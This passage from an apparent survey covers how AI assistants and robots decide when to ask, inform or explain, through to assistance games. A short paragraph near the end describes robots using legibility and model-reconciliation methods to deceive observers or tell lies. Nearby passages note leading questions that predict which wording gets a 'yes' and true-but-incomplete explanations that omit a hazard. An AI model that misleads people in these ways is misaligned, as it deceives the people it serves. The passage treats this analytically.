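The researchers estimated that users took five minutes on average to reply at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and about two days when the question was whether to present at a research meeting. Suppose reply times follow the exponential distribution the researchers used. In the calendar example, the user's decision is worth 8 and the assistant's own is worth 4. Asking subtracts 1, and for now waiting subtracts nothing. At her desk, the user replies within five minutes 63% of the time, so H(5)A, which means asking her and acting if she hasn't replied in five minutes, is worth about 5.5. This is better than moving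 the review at once, which is worth 4. On the handheld, she replies within five minutes only 8% of the time, so the same strategy is worth 3.3, and moving the review at once is better.

The quality of the agent's decisions matters too. According to Scerri and colleagues, H(5)A works well if the agent decides about as well as the user, and very badly if the user's decisions are ten times as good as the agent's. This explains why the early agents made serious mistakes after their time-outs.

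An agent should take the decision back when the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds what it would gain from the user's better judgement. Waiting forever can be the best strategy, even if the total harm could become large. If the harm grows at a steady rate and a reply is equally likely in every minute, an agent that was right to wait at the start is still right to wait ten minutes later. In Electric Elves, though, the harm grew faster the longer people waited in the room, so the best strategies usually ended with the agent deciding.

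The agent can also give someone more time to reply, for example by postponing the meeting for fifteen minutes. This helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because someone who is unlikely to answer probably won't do so in the extra time, and someone who is about to answer doesn't need it. Scerri and colleagues prove that no fixed number of postponements is best in every setting. In their setting, each postponement annoyed the other participants more than the last, so an agent that plans ahead chooses one long delay over many short ones. The agent that postponed a meeting almost 50 times did not plan ahead in this way.

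Scerri and colleagues implemented the choice of strategy as a Markov decision process, which is like a POMDP except that the agent can observe the state. In experiments, the agents acted alone more often when the penalty for changing the schedule was very low or very high, and handed over more decisions when it was moderate. Somebody still has to supply the estimates of reply times and decision quality that the approach needs.

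Sometimes the agent should wait before asking. Suppose a question lowers the outcome's value by 5 at nine, when the user is presenting, and by 1 at eleven, when the user is free. At p = 0.8, asking now is worth 3 and moving the review now is worth 4. Asking at eleven is worth 7 if the client is still available then. If the chance of that is 70%, waiting to ask is worth 0.7 × 7 = 4.9, so the assistant should wait. At 50%, waiting is worth 3.5 and the assistant should move the review now.

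Experiments on interruptions support taking timing seriously. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites a 2004 study by Adamczyk and Bailey, which found that how well people do a task depends on when they are interrupted, and a 2008 study by Mark and colleagues, which measured the burden of recovering from an interruption. The paper adds that recent frameworks for language-model agents all predict that timing should matter, but that none had measured the effect.

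### Telling people what they may not know

The same arithmetic applies to telling. In the noisy workshop from the last section, a robot announces that a part is defective and estimates a 70% chance that its partner heard. Say that the robot loses 10 points if she doesn't know and 1 point for each further announcement. If she has the same chance of hearing a repeat, the expected gain from repeating is 0.3 × 0.7 × 10 = 2.1 points, which is more than 1, so the robot should repeat itself. The chance that she still doesn't know is then 9%, so a third announcement would gain only 0.63 points and the robot should stop. If she missed the first announcement because of a drill that is still running, she will probably miss the second as well, so pointing at the part is better.

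*A Unified Decision-Theoretic Model for Information Gathering and Communication Planning* (Renoux, Veiga and colleagues, 2020) builds a full planning model, com-POMDP-IR (a communicating POMDP with information rewards), around such estimates. In its example, a robot patrols a corridor with an alarm and reports to an operator who can't see the alarm. The robot keeps one probability for the alarm's color and another for the color the operator believes it has. At each step, it chooses both a physical action, such as moving or looking at the alarm, and a message, which can be "red", "green" or nothing.

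Two parameters describe how the operator's belief changes. θ₁ is the chance that a message arrives, and θ₂ is the chance that her belief stays the same when the robot says nothing. After the message "red", the robot assigns probability θ₁ · θ₂ to her believing "red".

The designers give the robot a reason to inform the operator by letting it bet at every step that the alarm has a certain color and that the operator believes it does. The robot receives a reward of 10 if both are true and a penalty otherwise. The designers choose a confidence level β and set the penalty so that the expected reward from betting is positive only if the product of the two probabilities exceeds β². With β = 0.8, the penalty is about 17.8 and the product must exceed 0.64. The robot can raise the first probability by looking at the alarm and the second by sending the operator a message, so one plan can include both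 actions.

Renoux and colleagues ran 500 episodes of each experiment in a simulation where the alarm is usually red. With β = 0.6, the robot could say "red" once and collect its reward without ever looking, and with β = 0.9 it couldn't become confident enough about one of the colors. Setting β to 0.8 for red and 0.7 for green gave sensible reports. They then added a simulated operator who raised the alarm whenever she received the message "red". When every message arrived, the pair did as well as a single controller making both parties' decisions. Losing 1% of messages made no significant difference, and with 10% lost the results were still good on average but varied more. These results are for a well-tuned robot, since the researchers chose the best β for each loss rate.

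No people took part in these tests, and the model of the operator is limited. The robot can't process anything she says, and one number set by the designer represents everything she might learn by other means. The formula for messages also ignores what she believed before. If 30% of messages get lost, a robot that is certain she believes "red" and says "red" again will then be only 70% sure that she believes it. The model also becomes too large to solve when there are many facts to report.

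### Telling, asking and commanding in one plan

Unhelkar, Li and Shah (2020), in *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, gave a robot more to say and tested it with people. Their framework, CommPlan, uses a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is what the person intends to do next. In the test task, a person and a robot arm prepare four meals in a shared kitchen. The person makes sandwiches and the robot pours juice, and they can't both work at the same station at once. The robot chooses among three kinds of message, and for each kind it has a separate assumption about the response:

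| Message | Example | Assumed response |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | The robot announces which station it will use next | With some probability, she avoids that station |
| Ask | "Where are you going?" | She replies 90% of the time, and the robot receives a true answer in 90% of those cases |
| Command | The robot asks her to make the next sandwich at a given station | With some probability she complies, but only if she is at the pantry |

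The robot pays a penalty if it announces a step and doesn't carry it out. It also pays for interrupting:

cost = ρₐ · ρ_b^(1 − t/h)

where t is the time since its last message and h is the length of the period in which a second message is especially disruptive. With the values Unhelkar and colleagues chose (ρₐ = 1, ρ_b = 15, h = 3 seconds), the cost of speaking again starts at 15 and falls to about 6 after one second, 2.5 after two and 1 after three, where it stays. They stress that this is only one possible formula, and that researchers know little about what communication costs people.

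They learned how people move around the kitchen from twelve recorded runs by three people, with no communication. They specified the effects of the robot's messages by hand because recordings of people responding to a robot are hard to collect. A robot needs some policy for talking before anyone can record how people respond to it, and a bad policy may put people off.

Fifteen people each worked with three versions of the robot. One never spoke. Another followed rules written by the developers, such as asking a question when no destination had a probability above 0.35. The third used CommPlan, which chose movements and messages together every 0.3 seconds.

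| Version | Average team reward | Average time | Messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292.2 | 95.4 s | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | −312.2 | 98.7 s | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236.4 | 88.4 s | 5.4 |

CommPlan earned significantly more reward than either alternative. The differences in time (p = 0.11) and in participants' ratings were not significant. The number of messages can't explain the result, because the robot with hand-written rules sent only one fewer message than CommPlan but scored worse on average than the silent robot.

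CommPlan had another advantage in the comparison, though, because the rule-following robot chose its movements using a model without messages and so couldn't plan its route around a request it was about to make. The study is therefore evidence for planning speech and movement together, more than for any particular rule about when to speak. It was also small, and the researchers guessed the reply rates and applied them to every participant. CommPlan sometimes repeated itself needlessly, and participants said they wanted more back-and-forth conversation.

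### Successors built on language models

A POMDP needs a list of possible wishes and replies, which nobody can write out for ordinary conversation. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have a language model generate them. Their method, REVOIR, works as follows:

1. The language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
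2. It drafts several questions and simulates how a user with each intention would answer them.
3. For each simulated answer, it updates the scores and estimates how good the best available action would then be.
4. The agent asks the best question if its expected value, minus the costs to the user, is higher than that of acting now.

In a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked. General-purpose reasoning models asked fewer questions the more they reasoned. Language models simulated the users in these tests. The researchers gave the agent a model of the user that differed from the simulator, which makes the test fairer, but real people may differ from both.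 A later section covers how often deployed agents ask.

REVOIR also accounts for the possibility that the user will correct the agent after it acts. By its calculation, asking often has no advantage when corrections are easy. In the calendar example, if the user can reverse an unwanted move with a total loss of 3, moving the review at p = 0.8 is worth 8 − 0.6 = 7.4, which is better than asking. But she has to notice the move first. If she notices only half the time and an unnoticed move still means a loss of 20, the average loss from a mistake is 11.5, moving is worth 5.7, and the assistant should ask.

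REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a series of questions that is worth asking. Suppose that moving the review works only if both the user and her colleague agree, and each agrees with probability 0.5. One "yes" raises the chance of success to 0.5, which is still too low to justify the move, so a single question loses 1 and REVOIR would not ask it. But asking the second person only if the first agrees is worth 0.25 × 10 − 1.5 = 1.

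Other recent methods differ in how they value a question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rates questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, to improve the agent's later use of tools. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that this measure can favor questions that make no difference to the task. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, weigh the expected gain from a question against the user's effort, as REVOIR does. Across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, with a lead of up to 1.36 points of utility where questions were burdensome. It doesn't require tuning a confidence threshold for each task, but the agent still needs an estimate of how burdensome a question is to the user.

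### An action nobody can undo

Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to permanently delete an old archive. Deletion is worth 10 if the user no longer needs the archive and −1,000 if she does. The threshold for acting without asking rises to 1 − 1/1000 = 0.999. Hardly any estimate of a person's wishes is that accurate. In an earlier section, an assistant with a slightly wrong view of how carefully its user plans was 98% sure when it should have been 73% sure.

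A single question may not be enough either. If p = 0.8 and one reply in ten is wrong, deleting after one "yes" is worth 7.2 − 20 − 1 = −13.8, so the assistant should leave the archive alone. A second, independent confirmation raises the value to about 2.7. This is a reason to make people type a file's name before they delete it. Typing the name helps prevent deletion by a careless click, but a user who has confused two archives will confirm the wrong one both times.

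A mistake here can't be corrected afterwards, so the argument for acting first and apologising later doesn't apply. Leaving the archive alone also keeps both options open. When the decision depends on the third decimal place of a guess, the fixed constraints that users of Electric Elves requested are more dependable than the calculation. The section on assistance games covers a related case, in which the person can stop the agent before it acts.

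### A person who approves everything

Some users say yes to every request, so a "yes" from them leaves p unchanged. At p = 0.8, an assistant that trusts their answers expects 7 from asking but gets 3 on average, one less than if it had moved the review without asking. The damage is greater when the move is probably unwanted. At p = 0.3, the assistant would have left the review alone if it couldn't ask, but it expects asking to be worth 2. It asks, the user says yes, and it moves the review, for an average result of 3 − 14 − 1 = −12. The move also looks authorised, because the user approved it.

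The assistant can look for signs that a user is approving its proposals without reading them. If it was 80% sure on average that each of 30 proposals was right, and the user considered each one, the chance of 30 approvals in a row would be about 0.1%. If she does approve all 30, she may not be reading them, or the assistant may have underestimated how often it was right. It can partly tell which by checking how often she later reverses what she approved.

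The agent's own requests may make people's answers less reliable. Mirsky and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests burden people, and that handing someone a decision doesn't help if they lack the context, time or expertise to make it. CommPlan penalizes frequent messages, but keeps the chance of a true answer at 0.9 however often the robot asks. A better response model would lower that chance as requests accumulate, so that the agent takes into account how a trivial question today makes later answers less trustworthy. The agent can then save its questions for decisions that matter, or phrase them so that the person can't just say "yes", as in "Thursday at three or Friday at ten?"

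### A question that changes the situation

The formula for the value of information can't give a negative result, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. This assumes that asking has no effect except to produce an answer. In practice, the other person also learns something from the question. Suppose that the assistant has to ask the colleague instead of the user, with the same numbers as before, and p is now the chance that he is willing to move the meeting. If he learns that a client wants the hour, he may conclude that his project matters less. Count this as a loss of 4. He will learn it whether the assistant asks him or just moves the meeting, so the upper threshold stays at 0.95. But asking reveals it even if he says no, while waiting doesn't, so the lower threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.5. At p = 0.3, the assistant should now leave the meeting alone and say nothing, whereas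 before it should have asked.

Asking a question can also change what a person wants. CommPlan assumes that "Where are you going?" affects what the person says but not where she goes. But someone who was undecided might hear it as a complaint and go elsewhere, and a user who had never thought about Friday may agree to it because the assistant mentioned it. The belief update in the first section doesn't cover these cases, because it assumed that the user's wish stays the same while the assistant finds out about it. A planner can represent the change by modeling how the question affects the user's wish as well as which answers are likely. It can then also predict which wording will get a "yes". The section on manipulation discusses such leading questions.

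## Planning for what the person believes about the agent

People draw conclusions from what they see an agent do, so its actions alone can surprise or mislead them. Someone who thinks a robot is lost may block it, switch it off or call for help. To predict such reactions, the agent needs an estimate of the person's model of it, called the human mental model in the 2017 architecture.

### Four properties of a route

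Suppose a nurse is watching a delivery robot leave a hospital pharmacy. The corridors form a grid, and each block has a path cost of 4. The ward is two blocks east and two blocks north, so the shortest routes there that the nurse knows have a total cost of 16. A laboratory is three blocks north of the pharmacy. The robot is going to the ward, and it knows about a new service passage that the nurse doesn't. The passage starts one block west of the pharmacy and comes out at the ward, which brings the total cost of the trip down to 10.

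Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, define three properties that the robot's behaviour can have:

- A route is explicable if it is close to one the nurse expects the robot to take.
- A route is legible if it reduces her uncertainty about what the robot is trying to do, such as which room it is heading for.
- The start of a route is predictable if it leaves few ways to finish, given that she knows the goal.

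A route can also be explained, which means that the robot has corrected her model so that the route makes sense there. Here are three routes to the ward before the robot has explained anything:

| Route | Does it match what she expects? | Her probability for the ward after one block | Shortest ways to finish after two blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, north, east, east | Yes | 0.50 | 1 |
| East, north, east, north | Yes | 0.88 | 2 |
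| West, then the passage | No | 0.50 | None on her map |

If the nurse knows that the robot is going to the ward, starting with two blocks north is predictable, because it leaves only one short way to finish. If she doesn't know, this route isn't legible, because the robot could be going to the laboratory until it turns east. Going east first and then north is legible but not predictable. Both routes are explicable. The route through the passage has none of these properties, but if the robot tells her about the passage, it changes her map, and she can see that the path it had already planned is the shortest way to the ward.

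### Scoring legibility and explicability

The probabilities in the table follow a formula by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. They assume that an observer expects efficient movement, so a detour on the way to a goal counts as evidence against that goal:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

Here S is the start, Q is the robot's current position, C(S→Q) is the cost of the path so far, and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching goal G from a given point. Suppose the nurse considers both rooms equally likely at first, and costs are measured in blocks. After one block east, the robot is still on a four-block route to the ward, so the ward keeps its full weight of 1. Reaching the laboratory would now take five blocks in total instead of three, which gives it a weight of e⁻² ≈ 0.14. The probability of the ward is therefore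 1/1.14 ≈ 0.88.

The legibility of a whole path is a weighted average of the probability of the true goal G*:

legibility = ∫ f(t) · P(G* | path up to t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) = T − t, where T is the total duration, gives more credit for revealing the goal early. If the nurse updates after each block, the route that starts east scores 0.90 and the one that starts with two blocks north scores 0.56.

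Dragan and colleagues define predictable motion as the efficient motion an observer would expect if she knew the goal, which is closer to what Sreedharan and colleagues call explicable. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues support the claim that legibility and predictability can conflict. For example, when a robot arm reaches for one of two side-by-side cups, people who know which cup is the goal expect a straight reach, but a curve away from the other cup is more legible because it shows the goal sooner.

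A robot arm can exaggerate its motion too much, so Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limit how far the motion can depart from what people expect. In their tests with novices, legibility increased within this limit, but beyond it the motion became confusing and people were much less confident that they knew the robot's intention. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task that people shared with a robot. Her results suggest that both kinds of motion improve performance, trust and comfort.

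Explicability depends on the distance D between the robot's plan π and the nearest plan π′ that the person expects:

explicability(π) = −min D(π, π′)

The distance can be the difference in cost on her map, or the number of actions that differ. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, add it to the robot's own costs and choose the plan that minimises

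cost(π) + w · D(π, π′)

where w sets how much a surprise matters. If the surprise w · D comes to 8 for the passage, the passage scores 18 and the robot takes the corridors for 16.

Zhang and colleagues do not need the person's map for this. They have people watch a robot and label each action with the task it seems to serve. An action that people can't connect to any task counts as inexplicable, and the explicability of a plan is the share of its actions that have a label. A statistical model learns to predict the labels, and the planner uses these predictions while searching for a plan.

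Zhang and colleagues tested this with a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy but looked the same as the light ones, so the robot's least-effort plan could seem needlessly long. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight towers. They could connect 77.8% of the actions to the task when the robot followed the least-effort plan and 97.3% when it followed the explicable one. On a scale of 1 to 10, they rated the least-effort plans 6.92 for comprehensibility on average and the explicable plans 9.65. Both differences were significant. The towers were cases where the researchers expected the least-effort plan to look odd, so these figures measure how much the method can help in such cases, not how often robots confuse people.

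### Correcting the person's model

An explicable plan can be inefficient, and sometimes the robot can't carry it out at all. The alternative is model reconciliation, in which the robot keeps its best plan and corrects the person's model until that plan is also the best one in her model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To move a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. The person thinks tucking is unnecessary because she is missing three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

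The robot looks for the smallest explanation as follows:

1. It starts from the person's model and finds the best plan there. This is to pick up the block, drive and put it down, which is one step shorter than the robot's plan.
2. It makes one correction to her model, always taken from its own model, and plans again. It does this for each possible correction.
3. If its own plan is now as cheap as any other, it stops and tells her that correction. If no single correction is enough, it tries pairs, then sets of three.

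With each action costing 1, the single corrections have these effects:

| Correction | The robot's plan in the corrected model |
|---|---|
| Driving requires a tucked arm | The best plan |
| Driving requires a lowered torso | Impossible, because she doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso |
| Tucking also lowers the torso | Possible, but still one step too long |

So the robot says only that it can't drive without tucking in its arm. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation. "Complete" means no plan is better than the robot's in the corrected model. The robot could instead list every difference between the models, but that list may be far too long, though it is easy to compute. Or it could list only the differences that concern actions in its plan, but then the person might still see a better alternative.

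The smallest explanation may stop working when the person learns more. Suppose a technician later tells her, correctly, that driving requires a lowered torso. She still doesn't know that tucking lowers it, so the plan that made sense before now looks impossible. With a monotonic explanation, the plan keeps making sense to her whatever other true corrections she receives. Here that takes two facts, for example that driving requires a tucked arm and that tucking also lowers the torso.

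There may also be more than one smallest explanation. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory. The search can account for this if a designer gives each correction its own weight, but someone has to find out what those weights are.

### Whether to conform or explain

In the hospital, the robot can take the corridors the nurse expects, take the passage and explain it, or take the passage and say nothing. Suppose that saying nothing carries a penalty of 8, because the route is surprising and the nurse may stop the robot to check it.

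| Option | If explaining costs 3 | If explaining costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, with an explanation | 10 + 3 = 13 | 10 + 9 = 19 |
| Corridors | 16 | 16 |
| Passage, without an explanation | 10 + 8 = 18 | 10 + 8 = 18 |

The robot should explain if one short sentence is enough, but take the corridors if explaining would mean calling the nurse away from a patient. In general, the robot's total penalty is 10 plus the smallest of three amounts: 6 for the longer route, the penalty for explaining, or the penalty for surprising the nurse. If she is on the phone and barely watching, the penalty for surprising her may be only 1, and the robot should use the passage without explaining.

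An explanation also helps only if she takes it in. If she misses it with probability m, the expected cost of explaining is 3 + 8m, which is less than 6 when m is below 0.375.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, make this trade-off during planning. Their method, MEGA, chooses a plan π and a set of corrections E together, minimising

|E| + α · (cost(π) − cost of the robot's best plan)

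where |E| is the number of corrections and α sets how much the robot's extra costs matter. The plan must also be the best one in the person's corrected model, so MEGA never leaves a surprise unexplained.

In their demonstration, a robot has to photograph a particular spot in a damaged building. Its commander has an old map, and the route she expects is blocked. With a low α, the robot clears rubble from another route and tells her only about the blockage. With a higher α, it takes its shortest route, through newly opened passages, and gives her three corrections. Even the most explicable plan needs an explanation here, because the robot can't do what she expects.

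MEGA is slow because it has to solve a new planning problem for each corrected model. For one problem with a bartending robot, the search took 19 seconds when the models differed in two ways and about 93 minutes when they differed in ten. If α changes, the robot can reuse most of the search.

### How people give and use explanations

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reports two studies with this kind of map. In one, 22 students played the robot and had to justify 12 routes to a teammate with a faulty map by marking corrections on it. Twelve of the students only had to show that each route worked and was the best one, and they mostly marked every difference between the two maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly found the smallest complete explanation. People can evidently produce such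 explanations, but these students did so because the researchers asked them to be brief.

Some of their explanations went beyond the theory. Many participants added written comments, and some compared the route's cost with that of alternatives. Others, explaining a route the robot had already driven, left out corrections that a teammate could infer from watching. For example, a teammate who sees the robot drive through a corridor they thought was blocked can work out that the corridor is clear.

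In the other study, 27 people played the commander. They saw 12 maps, each with a plan, and had to decide whether it was the best plan or just one that worked. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation. The researchers also warned them that they would lose 400 points for approving an impossible plan, though none of the plans were impossible.

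Most people who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly, and most participants said their trust in the robot had grown. The accuracy results cover only cases where someone asked, so they can't show how much the explanations helped.

The study also measured the trade-off from the robot's side:

| Type of plan | Average cost to the robot | Average number of corrections |
|---|---|---|
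| The robot's best plan | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced plan | 8.5 | 1 |
| Explicable plan | 16 | 0 |

The balanced plan is the best of these by MEGA's formula when α is between about 0.13 and 0.5, though this range is rough because the averages come from different sets of maps. The plan also helped the participants less than it helped the robot. Its shorter explanation saved the robot some communication, but the plan still looked wrong on the participants' maps, so they stopped to ask for explanations about as often as they did with the robot's best plan.

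Participants asked about explicable plans less often, but still about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these remaining questions to the game's penalties, which encouraged caution, and to the effort of checking a route. The theory assumes that people recognise the best plan on their own map, but these participants often couldn't be sure. They also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other, so a single value of α is unlikely to suit everyone.

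### Choosing what to say first

A robot can also explain itself by describing its plan. It would seem natural to start with the first step, but Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, found that this is an inefficient way to tell people what the robot is trying to do. Their robot estimates which plans the listener thinks it might have, and chooses the statement o that maximises

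log P(o | π_R) − log E[P(o | π)]

where π_R is its actual plan and the average E runs over all the plans the listener considers possible. The best statement is true of the robot's plan and of few others. If the nurse thinks the robot is equally likely to go to the ward or the laboratory, and expects it to start north either way, "I will go north" tells her nothing. "I will stop at the ward" settles the question.

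In one study, ten people read descriptions of a warehouse robot's plans and tried to guess its goal from three options. The plans averaged about nine steps.

| Order of description | How much of the plan people needed |
|---|---|
| Most informative steps first | 85% correct after a fifth of the plan |
| Last step first | About half the plan to do as well |
| First step first | Nearly the whole plan to do as well |

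The robot usually began with the objects it would collect and the door it would leave by. This order had a significant advantage over both others, though the evidence was weaker for its advantage over the reverse order (p = 0.04). The study tested only how quickly people could identify a goal, and someone who has to keep out of the robot's way may care more about its next step.

In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, the same two researchers apply a similar idea to actions. They score a symbolic plan by taking a weighted average of how well each initial part of it reveals the goal, as in the formula by Dragan and colleagues. The robot calculates this score from its estimate of how the observer sees the task, which may differ from its own. On standard planning problems, more legible plans were generally less efficient, and some problems left little room for improvement.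 The researchers had to add a term to limit the loss of efficiency.

### When the robot doesn't know the person's model

All these calculations require an estimate of what the person believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume in their 2017 paper that the robot has her model, but in practice it may have to consider many possible models. If it is unsure about ten separate facts in her model, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions.

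A rough estimate of what the person knows is sometimes enough. Suppose the robot assigns probability q to the nurse already knowing about the passage. Explaining adds a penalty of 3 either way, for a total of 13, and saying nothing has an average total penalty of 10 + 8(1 − q). The robot should stay silent if q is above 0.625 and explain if it is below. It doesn't need an exact value of q unless q is close to that threshold.

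The robot can also wait for the person to ask a question. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a question such as "Why didn't you take the corridors?" into an extra constraint on the planning problem. The planner finds the best plan that meets the constraint and compares it with the original. In the hospital example, the robot would answer that the corridors cost 16 and the passage costs 10. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) uses the same approach for systems that combine discrete steps with continuous change. It also uses model reconciliation to explain why a problem has no solution.

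Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, call it unrealistic to assume that an assistive robot knows its user's mental model. Their robot, an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments, uses a language model to work out from the user's question where the user and robot disagree. If the user asks why it can't pick up the greenish cup, the language model matches her words to the robot's records. It then checks whether the robot knows that kind of object, whether it can already do what she wants, whether it has detected the object nearby, and whether something has to happen first.

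The user can also correct the robot. If the robot says that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, and she replies that the drawer is closed, the robot changes its own record. By contrast, the search that Chakraborti and colleagues describe corrects only the person, even when the robot's camera has made the mistake. But the user may be mistaken too, and a robot that accepts her correction will then act on her error. The method also starts only when she asks, so it can't help the robot anticipate that a route will surprise her. It therefore doesn't replace a model of her expectations when the robot is choosing what to do.

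### Several observers, and misleading ones

Behaviour that is clear to one person can confuse another. The nurse thinks the robot is going to either the ward or the laboratory, so if its first block is east, she gives the ward a probability of 0.88. A porter who thinks it is going to either the ward or a storeroom three blocks east of the pharmacy would, by the same formula, give the ward a probability of 0.5. He would need to see the robot go north. No first step is clear to both of them, but the robot could tell anyone within earshot, "I'm going to the ward."

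Explicability has the same problem. A cleaner who uses the service passage every day expects the robot to take it, and would find it strange if the robot used the corridors. If the robot averages the three people's expectations, it may choose a route that none of them expects. It does better if it considers who is watching and whose reaction matters most.

A robot can also use these methods to hide what it is doing. Zhang and colleagues suggest minimising their two measures to confuse an enemy, and Dragan extends her legibility formula to deception. To mislead the nurse, the robot would only have to maximise the probability she gives to the laboratory. Sreedharan and colleagues show that model reconciliation can generate lies, some of which they think could benefit a human-robot team. The search for an explanation stays truthful because every correction has to come from the robot's own model.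 Without that rule, the search would return whichever claims made the plan seem best, true or not.

Even true corrections can leave someone with the wrong impression. The smallest complete explanation contains just enough to make the robot's plan look best, and as with Fetch, another true fact may change that. If the service passage runs past an isolation room, the robot can tell the nurse about the passage without mentioning the room. A monotonic explanation has to include the room only if learning about it could make another route look better, so it can still leave out a room that adds a little to the passage's cost. If the robot's designers never gave the isolation room a cost, no search through the robot's model will bring it up.

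## Acting for a person whose goal is not known

Any agent that optimises a fixed goal can make the hospital robot's mistake with the isolation room, because it ignores whatever the goal leaves out, even when people care about it. In an assistance game, the agent tries to achieve what the person wants, but starts out unsure what that is.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game for one person H and one robot R. It consists of:

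- a set of world states s
- a set of actions a_H for the person and a set of actions a_R for the robot
- the probability T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) of each next state
- a set of reward parameters θ, each describing something the person might want
- a reward r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which both parties receive
- a starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ), which both parties know
- a discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count.

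Only the person sees θ. Both parties see the state and each other's actions, and both try to maximise

E[Σₜ γᵗ · r(sₜ, a_H, a_R; θ)]

For the calendar assistant, θ could describe how much the user minds losing a Friday morning compared with how much she wants to please a client. If she approves a move that she later regrets, the assistant also scores badly, so it gains nothing from her approval alone.

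Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot doesn't have to remember everything that has happened. The proof turns the game into a POMDP in which θ is the hidden part of the state.

### Learning and acting in one plan

In an older approach, the agent first infers a reward from people's behaviour and then optimises it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two flaws. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might conclude that it should want coffee itself, which is easy to fix by having it maximise her reward instead. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that a robot that only watches can miss useful information. She makes her coffee efficiently, without stopping to show the robot where the spare supplies are, and it can't ask her what a button does.

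*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compared the two approaches. According to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), the 2020 paper showed that if the person follows a fixed policy, the agent can find its best response by solving a POMDP. Learning what the person wants and acting on it are then parts of the same plan.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to get ready for tomorrow's client and then boards a flight. She is equally likely to want a product demonstration or a contract negotiation, and she can't answer until noon. Both need a meeting room, and the rooms will be gone by then. Booking one is worth 4. Ordering the equipment or inviting the lawyer is worth 6 if it suits her goal and −6 if it doesn't.

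| What the assistant does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Books a room and guesses what else she wants | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Finds out her goal at noon and only then starts work | 6 |
| Books a room now, asks at noon and then does the rest | 4 + 6 = 10 |

The last plan includes work that is useful whichever goal she has, and makes the rest depend on an answer she hasn't given yet. An assistant that plans this way also asks only questions that could change what it does. An agent that only tried to learn her reward would have just as much reason to ask whether she prefers coffee or tea, even if the answer wouldn't affect its actions. Shah and colleagues argue that assistance is better than reward learning alone for reasons like these.

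### Why people start to teach

The person in an assistance game also has a reason to change what she does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot making office supplies. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

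Say θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so if she were working alone she would make two staples. But a robot that expects this would conclude that she prefers staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

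If the robot responds in this way, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55, whereas someone working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. She teaches the robot, even though teaching was not given to her as a goal, because she benefits from what it does next.

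Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give instructive demonstrations. In their simulations with 500 randomly chosen rewards, a robot learned more from instructive demonstrations than from efficient ones. But the person was also simulated, so the results don't show whether real users teach this way.

### Assuming teaching that isn't happening

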